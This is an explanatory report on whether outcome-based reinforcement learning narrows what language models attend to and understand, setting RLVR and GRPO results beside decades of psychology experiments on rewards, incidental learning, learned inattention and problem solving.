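# Does outcome-based reward narrow what a trained model attends to and understands?

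## What is outcome-based reward, and what would it mean for it to narrow a model?

Outcome-based reward is a training score that depends only on the final result of an attempt, not on how the model reached it. A mathematical answer scores 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it does not, and a computer program scores 1 if it passes its tests. Since late 2024, AI developers have relied heavily on such scores to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. The method has worked well, but it has also raised a suspicion that psychologists and economists have long studied in people, that paying them for results makes them notice and understand less. A model scored only on its final answer might come to ignore whatever does not help produce that answer.

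### Three stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. Developers set these parameters in stages.

Pretraining comes first. The network works through an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

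$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. Every token counts. A date, a joke and the last step of a proof all add to the loss, so pretraining favours learning anything that helps to predict any of them. The result is a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France: a pretrained model may carry on by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing out a quiz.

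Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. Developers collect example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to imitate them. The loss is the same as before, but it is computed only on the tokens of the answer. After this stage, a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is Paris.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no answer to imitate. The model writes its own attempts and a program scores them. In one of Lambert's examples the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, and the checker pulls the final number out of the response and compares it with 77. In another the task is a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker runs the function on three inputs. The simple function in his example passes, although it repeats so much work that it becomes uselessly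 slow for large n. A fast version would earn the same 1. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the rule in one line:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)].$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, ans(y) is the final answer taken from the response, and a(x) is the reference answer. The expression equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so nothing else in y affects the score. The older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) differs only in what the reward depends on. A second network, trained on human preferences, scores the whole response, so tone and explanation can raise or lower the reward.

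According to Lambert, RLVR can also involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, while SFT usually passes over its examples once or twice. If rewarding results has side effects, this repetition gives them many chances to build up.

### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, written π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x): the probabilities with which it produces each possible response y to a prompt x. Training aims to raise the average reward over the training prompts D and over the responses that the model itself produces:

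$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Nobody can differentiate an answer key, but the model's own probabilities are differentiable, and that is enough. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the slope of J into an average over sampled responses, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

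The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token y<sub>t</sub> more likely. The factor A, called the advantage, states how much better the response did than the model usually does on that prompt. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. (Subtracting the usual score leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy.)

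RLVR averages reward over the model's own responses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) contrasts this with SFT, where the responses come from a fixed outside source and nothing pushes probability away from bad ones. An RLVR update can only strengthen or weaken things the model already writes at least occasionally.

A popular way to compute the advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the yardstick:

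$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G).$$

Suppose the model makes five attempts at a problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.4. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The original version then divides these by the group's standard deviation, about 0.49, which gives roughly +1.22 and −0.82. That scaling gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, so some later versions drop it.

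Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. A false step in a right attempt gets +0.6 if a later step happened to cancel it, and a page of good reasoning gets −0.4 if the attempt goes wrong in the last line. Some of this averages out over many attempts, because sound steps turn up more often in attempts that end well, but a bad habit that reliably leads to right answers does not. *DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage depends only on the steps that end at or after it.

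Now suppose all five attempts are right. The mean is 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all five are wrong. Lambert notes that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Once a model reliably gets the answer, the reward does not push it towards a better method or a fuller grasp of the problem. But a zero advantage does not erase anything either. If RLVR damages a skill that its problems never require, the damage must be a side effect of changes made for other reasons, which can happen because all skills share the same parameters.

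Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference is usually the base model, meaning the model before the training stage under discussion. If a base model solves a certain kind of problem by algebra half the time and by a diagram half the time, and after training it uses algebra 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical policies would give 0. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.51, so the result depends on which order a study uses. Some developers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the training objective to keep the model near its starting point, though many recipes for reasoning models omit this penalty. A large divergence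 doesn't necessarily indicate harm. The move to algebra might simply be an improvement, or the model might lose a method that it will need on the next problem.

### What "attends to" and "understands" mean for a model

The word "attention" is ambiguous here because it has three meanings. In psychology, it means selecting some of what reaches the senses for further processing, which leaves less processing for the rest. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, it is a calculation. For each token, the network assigns positive weights that add up to one across the tokens in the context, and uses those weights to blend information from the tokens. More loosely, a model attends to a part of its input if its output depends on that part.

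Dependence is the sense that matters most for narrowing. A large attention weight shows that information could pass from one token to another, but later layers may discard it, and the answer might have been the same without it. To test dependence directly, an experimenter can give the model a contract in which one clause reverses the answer to a question, then delete the clause and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on the clause, whatever its attention weights were. Similarly, if shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question changes the answer, the model depends on their order, which it should ignore. The same tests can be run on people, so only this sense allows a fair comparison between the two literatures. It also fits how the reward works, since the checker evaluates only the model's outputs.

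In this report, "understands" means performing well on questions that never counted towards the reward. A model rewarded for the final answers to algebra problems shows understanding in this sense if it can also find the error in someone else's solution, or solve a problem after one of its conditions changes. This definition doesn't cover whether a model has any inner grasp of what it writes.

Whether outcome-based reward narrows a model depends on what the model is compared with, as an experiment by Yin and colleagues shows. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong checker. The model became broader than it had been before training. Its score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on a standard mathematics test, and from 58.5% to 82.9% on a test of writing short programs, although the training problems contained almost no programming.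 Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the quality of open-ended replies, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. But it was narrower than a second model, which they trained from the same base on 5,000 conversational prompts, scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. That second model did about as well in mathematics and reached 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.

### Not learned, not used, lost

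A low score after training can have three causes. The model may never have acquired the skill, it may still have the skill but no longer apply it, or it may have lost the skill, meaning that neither prompting nor repeated sampling brings it back. Telling these apart requires testing the base model as well as the trained one, and testing the trained one both normally and with extra prompting or repeated sampling.

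| | Base model, given its best chance | Trained model, ordinary use | Trained model, asked for the skill or sampled many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned | fails | fails | fails |
| Not used | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Lost | succeeds | fails | fails |

The conversational gap in the experiment by Yin and colleagues seems to reflect a skill the model had not learned. The base model was already poor at open-ended replies, and more reward of the same type did not help much. Another group trained a model with a right-or-wrong checker on 46 times as many prompts, and it scored almost the same, at 30.3%.

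Fiction writing provides a likely example of a skill that a model has but doesn't use. In a 2026 discussion, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman observed that models trained with reinforcement learning keep returning to the same story themes and character names, according to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Such a model can surely still produce other names, and asking it for an unusual one would settle the question.

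*DeepSeekMath* reports a clear candidate for loss, though the cause was further training on text, not outcome-based reward. A small model solved 13.0% of a set of programming problems at the start, 40.0% after training on code, and 17.0% after a further round of training on mathematics, a drop researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on code and mathematics together in one round kept the score at 39.4%. These figures come from a single attempt per problem, so they make loss likely but don't prove it.

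Repeated sampling is the stricter test, and the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries, and about a 98% chance in 200. A skill that seems lost after one attempt may therefore only be rare, and whether it counts as lost always depends on how many attempts were made. Yin and colleagues ran this check on 90 hard competition problems and found no loss, as their model trained on right answers beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 32.

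### Sutskever's conjecture

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, applied the old suspicion about rewards to language models. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he was puzzled that models did very well on difficult evaluations while their economic effect lagged far behind. In his programming example, a user points out a bug, and the model apologises and fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the two can alternate indefinitely.

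Sutskever offered two explanations. The one he called more whimsical was that reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", and too unaware, even though it also makes them more aware in other ways. In the terms used above, the bug story is a failure of dependence, because the first bug is still in the conversation but the model doesn't take it into account when it fixes the second. The model also looks more like it failed to use a skill than lost it, because it can fix either bug when someone mentions it.

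His rival explanation is the choice of training tasks. Pretraining uses all the text available, so it requires little choice of data. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score them, and people have to decide which ones to build. Sutskever suspected that developers, who want good results on release day, take inspiration from the evaluations that outsiders will use. High scores would then be weak evidence of how well a model does other work, especially if models generalise poorly. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

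Sutskever illustrated the problem with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models are like the first student, only more so. The comparison is persuasive, but it supports the rival explanation better than the conjecture, because the first student is narrow as a result of what he practised. If he had spent the 10,000 hours copying out worked solutions, with no contest to win, he would presumably have become just as narrow.

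To separate the two explanations, Yin and colleagues varied the reward and the problems independently. On mathematics problems, replacing the right-or-wrong checker with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 29.9% to 34.3%. On questions from many subjects, the same replacement raised it from 35.1% to 47.8%. Keeping the reward model but switching from mathematics problems to conversation raised it from 34.3% to 61.2%. In this experiment, the choice of problems mattered more than the choice of reward, as Sutskever's rival explanation would predict. The reward made a substantial difference only when answers could differ in more than their last line. However, the model was small, and the benchmark measures something close to what the reward model was built to reward. Writing a good conversational reply is also a very different task from remembering the first bug while fixing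 the second.

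## Do rewards narrow what people notice and remember?

Sutskever's suspicion about rewarded models has a precedent in research on rats. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that a rat running a maze learns something like a map of it. A broad map lets the rat choose a sensible new route when someone blocks the old one, while a narrow "strip map" contains little beyond the trained path. *Selective Attention and Incidental Learning* (Fennell, 1970), a review of the research that followed, reports that Tolman named four conditions that seemed to produce strip maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of the original path, and overly strong motivation or frustration. A reward can create two of these conditions at once, since it motivates the animal and gets it to repeat the path.

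### The cue-utilization hypothesis

In 1955, Bruner, Matter and Papanek tested whether motivation and repetition affect how broadly rats learn. They taught rats to choose correctly between black and white. Towards the end of training, the correct choice also followed a simple alternating pattern, though rats that already went by brightness didn't need it. The experimenters then removed the brightness cue, so only the pattern led to the reward. Moderately hungry rats learned the pattern faster than very hungry ones, which suggests that the moderately hungry rats had already picked some of it up. Rats that had stopped training once they mastered black and white also learned it faster than rats that had kept practising. Bruner and his colleagues concluded that high motivation and heavy practice make learning faster but narrower.

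A maze experiment by Johnson in 1952 suggests the same thing. *The effects of two kinds of drive on intentional and incidental learning* (Keenan, 1962) describes how Johnson ran thirsty rats through a T-shaped maze that also contained food, which they did not want at the time. The moderately thirsty rats learned the food's location better than the extremely thirsty ones did.

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, turned such results into a general rule. He defined the range of cue utilization as the total number of cues in a situation that an animal or person observes, responds to or connects with a response. He proposed that emotional arousal always shrinks this range and that irrelevant cues drop out first. Suppose a task requires three cues and a relaxed person uses six, half of them irrelevant. Moderate arousal that cuts the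 six to three removes only the irrelevant cues, so performance improves. Stronger arousal that leaves only two also removes a cue the task requires, so performance falls. The hypothesis explains why some arousal helps performance and more hurts it, and why performance suffers sooner on tasks that require many cues.

Fennell noticed a gap in Easterbrook's account. A person can drop the irrelevant cues first only if they already know which ones are irrelevant, and Easterbrook did not explain how arousal could help them tell.

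### Paying people to learn one thing

Incidental learning means learning something that nobody asked for or rewarded. Experimenters measure it in people by assigning one thing to learn and then giving a surprise test on another. Bahrick did this in 1954 with 74 people, who had to learn a series of geometric shapes in order. The shapes were filled with colours that were not part of the task. People who could earn more money for good performance learned the shapes faster than people with a low incentive, but remembered significantly less about the colours on the surprise test.

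Two years earlier, Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin had found a similar trade-off in performance. They asked 100 people to keep a pointer on a moving target while also handling an occasional second task. With money at stake, people tracked the target better and did worse on the second task. (Fennell describes that task as responding to lights and dials, whereas Tanck and Stokes (1963), in *Interrelationships Between Tracking Performance Measures, Control Dynamics, and the Effects of Incentives*, describe it as arithmetic.) The second task was still relevant, because participants knew the experimenters were measuring both, but it came up less often and people apparently treated it as less important.

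Both results fit Easterbrook's rule, but they equally fit a simpler account, in which people paid for learning shapes have good reason to study the shapes and ignore the colours, however calm they are. In 1959 Kausler, Trapp and Brewer repeated the experiment with shapes and colours, using anxiety instead of money. In one version they compared people with very high and very low scores on an anxiety questionnaire, and in another they gave instructions meant to make people feel that their self-esteem was at stake. The anxious groups learned the shapes better, as Bahrick's paid group had, but they remembered the colours just as well as the other groups did. Kausler and Trapp argued that Easterbrook had confused two effects of motivation: a general drive energises all of a person's responses, while an incentive directs effort towards particular ones.

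Anxiety did reduce incidental learning in two other experiments, by Silverman in 1954 and by Silverman and Blitz in 1956. Keenan suggested that a difference in layout might explain the conflict. In the 1954 experiment, participants looked at the material they had to learn and heard the incidental material. In the 1956 experiment, the incidental numbers appeared in a separate part of the display. In the experiment by Kausler and his colleagues, anyone who looked at a shape also saw its colour. Anxious people may therefore miss things that are separate from their task but still take in things that are part of it. Bahrick's paid participants missed even the colours in front of them, which looks more like a choice about what to study.

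Keenan's own experiment is harder to interpret. He had 40 students memorise 14 coloured figures by shape. Beforehand, he made some of them fail a test, deprived some smokers of cigarettes for two hours, or did both. Neither treatment significantly affected memory for the colours, but they didn't affect learning of the shapes either. With only ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

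Fennell counted 52 comparisons between more and less aroused groups, published from the year of Easterbrook's article onward. Narrowing appeared in 19 and did not appear in 30, and she could not classify the other three. In one of the clearer cases of narrowing, Rubin, Shantz and Smock promised children a favourite toy or a candy bar for doing well, then showed them four shapes for a fifth of a second. These children located shapes in the centre of the display more accurately than other children did, and shapes at the sides less accurately. However, in two experiments that measured the field of vision directly, aroused people saw further to the side. By 1970 the cue-utilization hypothesis had failed as a general law about arousal, although narrowing clearly happens in some conditions.

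A poor score on a surprise test also doesn't prove that people failed to notice something. In a 1953 experiment by Aborn, people looked at colour plates without being asked to memorise them. Those who then experienced a threatening failure remembered less. But the threat came too late to affect what they had first taken in, and some of the memory returned when Aborn removed the threat. In this report's terms, some of the information that seemed lost was only unused. *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory* proposes more generally that high arousal helps people retain information for a long time but makes it harder to recall straight away. If so, tests given immediately after learning will exaggerate how much aroused people have missed.

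### Before and after the reward

More recent experiments separate working for a reward from receiving one. Gable and Harmon-Jones used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones, such as a big T built from little Fs. How quickly people spot the large letter or the small ones shows whether they are attending broadly or to detail. The researchers found that people focused on detail while they were waiting to earn a reward and attended more broadly once they had it.

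van Steenbergen, Gable and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the bigger picture*, repeated the experiment to find out whether the brain's own opioids play a role. Each trial began with a cue that showed whether money was available. The participant then decided whether a string of letters was a real word and saw how much the answer had earned. A Navon figure sometimes appeared after the cue, sometimes after the result. All participants came twice, at least a week apart, and took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, on one visit and a placebo on the other.

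On placebo, participants attended more broadly after a gain. Naltrexone removed this effect but did not reduce the narrowing before the gain, so the two probably depend on different brain processes. The effects were small, and the analysis covered only 35 people. The narrowing explained about 0.2% of the variation in response speed and was not statistically significant on either visit alone. The prospect of money had a larger effect on the word task, where people answered faster but made more mistakes. Because the narrowing fades when the money arrives, it could explain a lasting gap in what someone knows only if the person missed something during it.

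### What people remember about rewarded things

Rewards can also change memory for the rewarded things. Madan, Fujiwara and colleagues (2012), in *High Reward Makes Items Easier to Remember, but Harder to Bind*, asked students to choose one word from each pair they saw. Half of the 36 words earned 10 points and half earned 1, and the students learned which were which by trial and error. By the last of 13 rounds, they chose the 10-point word 94% of the time. When points no longer mattered, they recognised the 10-point words as real words faster than the 1-point words, and recalled more of them.

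In two further experiments, students went through the same training and then studied short lists that mixed the old words with new ones. They had to recall only the words on the latest list. They recalled the valuable and low-value words equally often, but recalled the low-value ones earlier. They also mistakenly recalled valuable words from outside the latest list more often than low-value ones. The students knew the valuable words well but had more trouble remembering when they had last seen them. Madan and colleagues compare this to the effect of emotionally arousing material, which people often remember better than the circumstances around it.

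In other experiments, money improved memory for things people were not paid to remember. Meliss, Tsuchiyagaito and colleagues (2024), in *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli*, showed people 36 short videos of magic tricks and asked them to estimate how many people out of 100 could work out each one. Half of the participants expected a bonus, which was £0.10 per correct estimate in the first study. A week later, everyone took a surprise memory test on the tricks. Across three studies, with 77, 78 and 50 people, the groups expecting a bonus remembered more. Curiosity about a trick also improved memory, and the two effects did not depend on each other.

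Bahrick's paid participants remembered less of the incidental material, while those who judged the tricks remembered more. This is most likely because the incidental material played a different part in the two tasks. Memorising a triangle's shape doesn't require knowing its colour, but estimating how hard a trick is to work out requires watching it closely. If so, money increases attention to whatever seems useful for earning it, and memory follows attention. Deliberate effort probably doesn't fully explain the effect, though. *Incidental learning of rewarded associations bolsters learning on an associative task* (2016) cites an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which rewards improved the learning of a movement even though people did not know that the movement and the reward were connected.

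### Attention that follows past rewards

Past rewards can also draw attention to useless features, which psychologists call value-driven attentional capture. In a typical experiment, people earn money in a task where certain colours go with higher pay. They then do a different, unpaid search task in which colour is irrelevant. Many studies have found that an object in a formerly rewarded colour still distracts them. This is a different kind of narrowing from Easterbrook's, because attention goes to an irrelevant cue that he would have expected people to drop.

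De Cesarei, Mastria and Codispoti (2026), in *Distraction driven by reward history*, found that how much a formerly rewarded colour distracts people depends on the colour in the previous display. In their first experiment, 69 people identified letters whose colour signalled a high reward, a low reward or none. They then searched for the one different digit in a ring of six, where one of the other digits was coloured. Formerly rewarded colours did not slow the search overall. They were more distracting than unrewarded colours only when the previous display had contained an unrewarded colour. A second experiment, in which people earned donations to an environmental charity, had the same result. Past rewards can therefore bias attention, but a recent encounter with a rewarded colour may be enough to suppress that bias.

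Current rewards also do less to shut out distractions than the idea of narrowing suggests. In one experiment from *Monetary incentives have only limited effects on auditory distraction* (Bell, Mieth and colleagues, 2020), 113 people memorised lists in order while listening through headphones to a repeated sound, a repeated sound interrupted by an odd one, or sounds that kept changing. Participants could earn up to €5.76 for accurate recall. The money clearly improved their memory, but the odd sound disrupted them as much as it did without the reward. In a second experiment with spoken sentences, money slightly reduced the disruption, measured against silence, but the disruption remained large. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can choose to work harder at memorising but have little control over which sounds capture their attention.

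### When a good enough cue ends the search

None of this work explains how someone can keep missing a useful cue for a long time while doing well. Fennell suggested an explanation when she reconsidered the rats studied by Bruner, Matter and Papanek. The very hungry rats might have begun by noticing as much as the others, learned the brightness rule sooner, and then stopped looking for anything else. Hunger would then have mattered only because it made them learn faster. Alternatively, strong hunger might have narrowed their attention from the start.

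The effects of extra practice support this reading. Extra practice made the rats learn less about the additional cue, but in a 1957 experiment by Bahrick it made people learn more about incidental material. Fennell attributes such differences to how the learner finds out what matters. In an incidental-learning experiment, the experimenter tells people at the start what to learn, so those who have mastered it presumably have attention to spare for other material. A rat has to work out from its rewards which cues matter, and once brightness brings food every time, it makes no mistakes that would prompt it to look for another cue.

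This process is called learned inattention. In 2010 Hoffman and Rehder studied it by tracking people's eye movements as they learned to sort objects into categories. Learners concentrated on the features that told the categories apart. When they later had to learn a new distinction, based on features that had not mattered before, they did worse than people who had practised predicting an object's missing features. They were slow to attend to the newly relevant features because they had got used to looking away from them.

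Ignoring the other features does no harm as long as the chosen cue is correct and the task stays the same. If the cue is only partly right, the learner can get stuck in what Rich and Gureckis (2018) called a learning trap. For example, someone gathers berries that are red or green and grow on smooth or jagged leaves, with all four combinations equally common. Only red berries on jagged leaves are poisonous. If the first few red berries happen to come from jagged leaves, the gatherer may decide that all red berries are poisonous and stop eating them. Every meal after that is safe, so the rule seems perfect, but the gatherer misses a third of the edible berries.

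Trying a red berry now and then might not correct the mistake. Suppose that a good berry is worth 1 point and a poisonous one costs 3. To a gatherer who no longer looks at the leaves, red berries are poisonous half the time, so their average value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3) = -1.$$

Avoiding red berries is the best policy for a gatherer who sees only colour. Doubling the stakes would double the expected loss from eating them and make the gatherer even more reluctant to try one. To find a better policy, the gatherer has to look at the leaves again, and a long run of safe meals gives no reason to do so.

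People may learn about cues even when they seem to ignore them. In blocking, someone who knows that one cue predicts an outcome seems to learn little about a second cue that appears with it. In overshadowing, people seem to learn less about each of two cues when the cues appear together. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) looked for both effects in two large online studies where people could pick up the relationships incidentally, and found neither. Both effects appeared when they told people to learn the relationships. They conclude that people do learn about the neglected cues but set them aside when making a deliberate judgement. If this also happens in other tasks, some cases of learned inattention are failures to use knowledge that a better-chosen question could bring out.

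### Telling the causes apart

The experiments point to three causes of narrowing: arousal, a deliberate decision about where to put effort, and learned inattention. A 1968 experiment by Wachtel helps to separate the first two. Participants tracked a moving target and also responded to occasional lights, much as in the experiment by Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin. Some faced electric shocks that they could avoid by performing well, and others faced shocks that they could not avoid. Only the group with unavoidable shocks responded to the lights more slowly, so arousal does not always narrow attention. Fennell's explanation is that responding to the lights helped the other group avoid shocks, which gave them a reason to keep watching. Arousal can evidently narrow attention without any incentive, but an incentive that covers the whole task can counteract the narrowing.

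The three causes lead to different predictions about what happens when the conditions change.

| | What starts the narrowing | Effect of a larger reward | If a neglected detail starts to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Excitement, hunger or threat | More narrowing, if the reward is exciting | The person may go on missing it until they calm down |
| Deliberate effort | Knowing what pays | More effort on what pays, less on the rest | The person attends to it once they know that it pays |
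| Learned inattention | Finding a cue that works | Little change, as long as the cue keeps working | The person misses it until mistakes prompt a new search |

Deliberate effort best explains the effects of money. It explains why Bahrick's participants forgot the colours, why paid viewers remembered the magic tricks, and why anxiety did not have the same effect as pay. The evidence for arousal is weaker and less consistent. Learned inattention could do the most lasting damage, because it only needs a cue that keeps producing the right result, even without excitement or a large reward. Handing the berry gatherer a red berry on a smooth leaf and pointing out the leaf might help, but offering more money would not.

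## Do people understand less when they are paid for right answers?

Someone can notice everything in a problem and still understand it badly. To test whether rewards cause poor understanding, psychologists reward people for solving problems and then test whether they can also do something the reward did not require, such as find a simpler method, state the rule behind a success or remember the material a week later. The experiments that critics of rewards cite most often date from 1962 to 1987, and newer studies only partly support their findings.

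### The candle problem

In the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem, a person receives a candle, a box of tacks and a book of matches, and must attach the candle to a wall so that it burns properly without dripping wax on the table or floor. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Adults find this hard because they see the box as a container for tacks. Duncker called this difficulty functional fixedness.

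*Incentives and creativity in groups* (Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik, 2014) describes how Sam Glucksberg added cash prizes to the candle problem in 1962. His participants, all men, had 15 minutes. Some could win $5 for being among the fastest quarter, or $20 for being the fastest of all. The men competing for money failed less often and finished sooner than the others when the tacks lay beside an empty box, but did significantly worse when the tacks were in the box. Glucksberg argued that strong motivation strengthens whatever response is already dominant. This helps when a person's first idea is good, but someone who first thinks of tacking the candle straight to the wall will stick with that idea for longer.

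Ramm and colleagues repeated the harder version with 79 Norwegian students, offering about $170 to the fastest. Of those who could win a prize, 72% solved the problem, compared with 77% of those who could not. Solvers took 6.5 minutes on average with a prize and 5.4 without one. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment did not reproduce Glucksberg's result. It does not rule out his effect either, because both differences went in his direction and the sample was small. The solving times are compatible with anything from prizes making people about a minute faster to making them three minutes slower. When the students worked in pairs, all 25 pairs solved it, and those competing for a prize were slightly quicker.

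### Water jars

Glucksberg relied on a habit that people brought with them. In the water-jar task, which Abraham Luchins introduced in 1942, the experimenter creates the habit. A person has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a given amount of water. Suppose the jars hold 20, 100 and 5 litres and the target is 70. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

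$$B - A - 2C = 100 - 20 - 10 = 70.$$

After several problems of this kind, the jars hold 30, 65 and 5 litres and the target is 25. The practised method still works, since 65 − 30 − 10 = 25, but filling A and pouring off C is much quicker, since 30 − 5 = 25. Many people don't see the quicker method. Finally, the jars hold 30, 80 and 5 litres and the target is again 25. The practised method now gives 40, and only the quicker one works.

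In 1979 McGraw and McCullers gave students nine problems that required a long method, followed by a tenth that required a simpler one. Students promised $1.50 had more trouble with the tenth than unpaid students did. Both groups had the same practice, so practice alone can't explain the difference.

Even without payment, though, practice can make people much less likely to find a shorter method. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems and did not pay them for right answers. The students then met two problems that could be solved by either the practised method or a shorter one. The share who used the short method on both was 76% with no practice, 22% after one practice problem and 7% after 40. On the problem that only the short method could solve, 95% of the unpractised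 students succeeded, compared with 43% of those who had solved 40 practice problems.

The practice results gave no sign of this. The students with 40 problems got 98% of them right and spent 18 seconds on the last one, while students with five problems spent 41 seconds on theirs. The students had not lost the short method, however, and one failure was enough to bring many of them back to it. Across all the groups, 24 students used it on both of the first two test problems, and 44 used it on two further problems after meeting one that the long method could not solve.

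### Repeating a success and finding the rule

Barry Schwartz studied a harder case in 1982, in which people had to discover what earned the reward. They pressed two buttons to move a light from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner. Four presses of each button earned a small payment, in any order, so the number of successful sequences was

$$\frac{8!}{4!\,4!} = 70.$$

Most people settled on one sequence and repeated it. When Schwartz later asked participants to work out the rule, those who had earned rewards this way did worse than people new to the task.

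Someone who always presses left four times and then right four times earns the payment every time but, like the berry gatherer, can't tell from that success which rule is right. The order might matter, or only the first press, or only the totals. To find out, the person has to try sequences that may earn nothing.

Schwartz concluded that "reinforcement seems ineffective at producing anything but stereotyped repetition of what works". In their 1996 review, *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, Eisenberger and Cameron quote this line and object that Schwartz had rewarded people for simple, repetitive behaviour. In every study they knew of where repeated rewards harmed creativity or problem solving, people could earn the reward with very simple thinking or regardless of how well they did.

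Their counterexample is an experiment that Eisenberger ran with Selbst in 1994. Children received strings of letters and had to make either one word or six different words from each. Some earned a small sum, some a large one and some nothing. Afterwards, they all drew pictures based on printed circles. Compared with unpaid children, those who had earned a small reward for making six words drew pictures that were more original, and those who had earned a small reward for making one word drew pictures that were less original. A large reward had neither effect when the money was stacked in plain sight, but had the same effects as a small one when the experimenters put it out of view.

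The drawing experiment shows that people can be paid without becoming repetitive. Schwartz paid the same for the seventieth repetition of a sequence as for a new one, which gave participants no reason to explore. But making an original drawing is different from understanding a rule, so the experiment doesn't show that Schwartz's participants would have found the rule under a better payment scheme.

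### Facts and main ideas

Grolnick and Ryan tested understanding more directly in 1987, with 91 fifth-grade children who read a passage from a textbook. One group expected a graded test. A second expected questions but no grade, and a third was not told to learn anything. The first two groups recalled more facts than the third. But the graded group understood the passage's main ideas less well than either of the others, and about a week later it had also forgotten more of the facts.

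Both groups expected questions, so that expectation can't explain why the graded group understood less. The grade seems to be the cause, but a grade can threaten a child in a way that a bonus does not, so the study is better evidence about the effects of pressure than of payment.

### What remains a week later

Money can also affect how well people retain what they have already learned. *Providing Extrinsic Reward for Test Performance Undermines Long-Term Memory Acquisition* (Kuhbandner, Aslan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 60 students studied 30 Swahili words with their German translations. Half of the students then learned that they would earn €1 for each correct translation on a test. The others received the same amount on average from a lottery unrelated to their answers. In the next stage, all the students took the test on ten of the words, copied out ten others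 with their translations, and did not see the remaining ten. A week later, everyone took an unpaid test on all 30 words.

| Correct translations | €1 per right answer | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Tested words, first test | 60% | 74% |
| Tested words, a week later | 38% | 54% |
| Copied words, a week later | 25% | 42% |
| Words not seen again, a week later | 14% | 21% |

On the first test, students working for money also gave more translations that belonged to other words on the list, 10% against 2%. Kuhbandner and colleagues suggest that worry disrupted the students' recall and the prospect of a euro encouraged guessing. A week later, these students still knew 58% of the words they had got right on the first test, compared with 70% in the lottery group.

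The paid group may have known the list slightly less well from the start, in which case payment lowered their score on the tested words by less than 16 points. The last row of the table shows that they also remembered fewer of the words that the students had learned before anyone mentioned money and that the paid test did not include. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment also found no significant evidence that payment affected the three sets of words differently.

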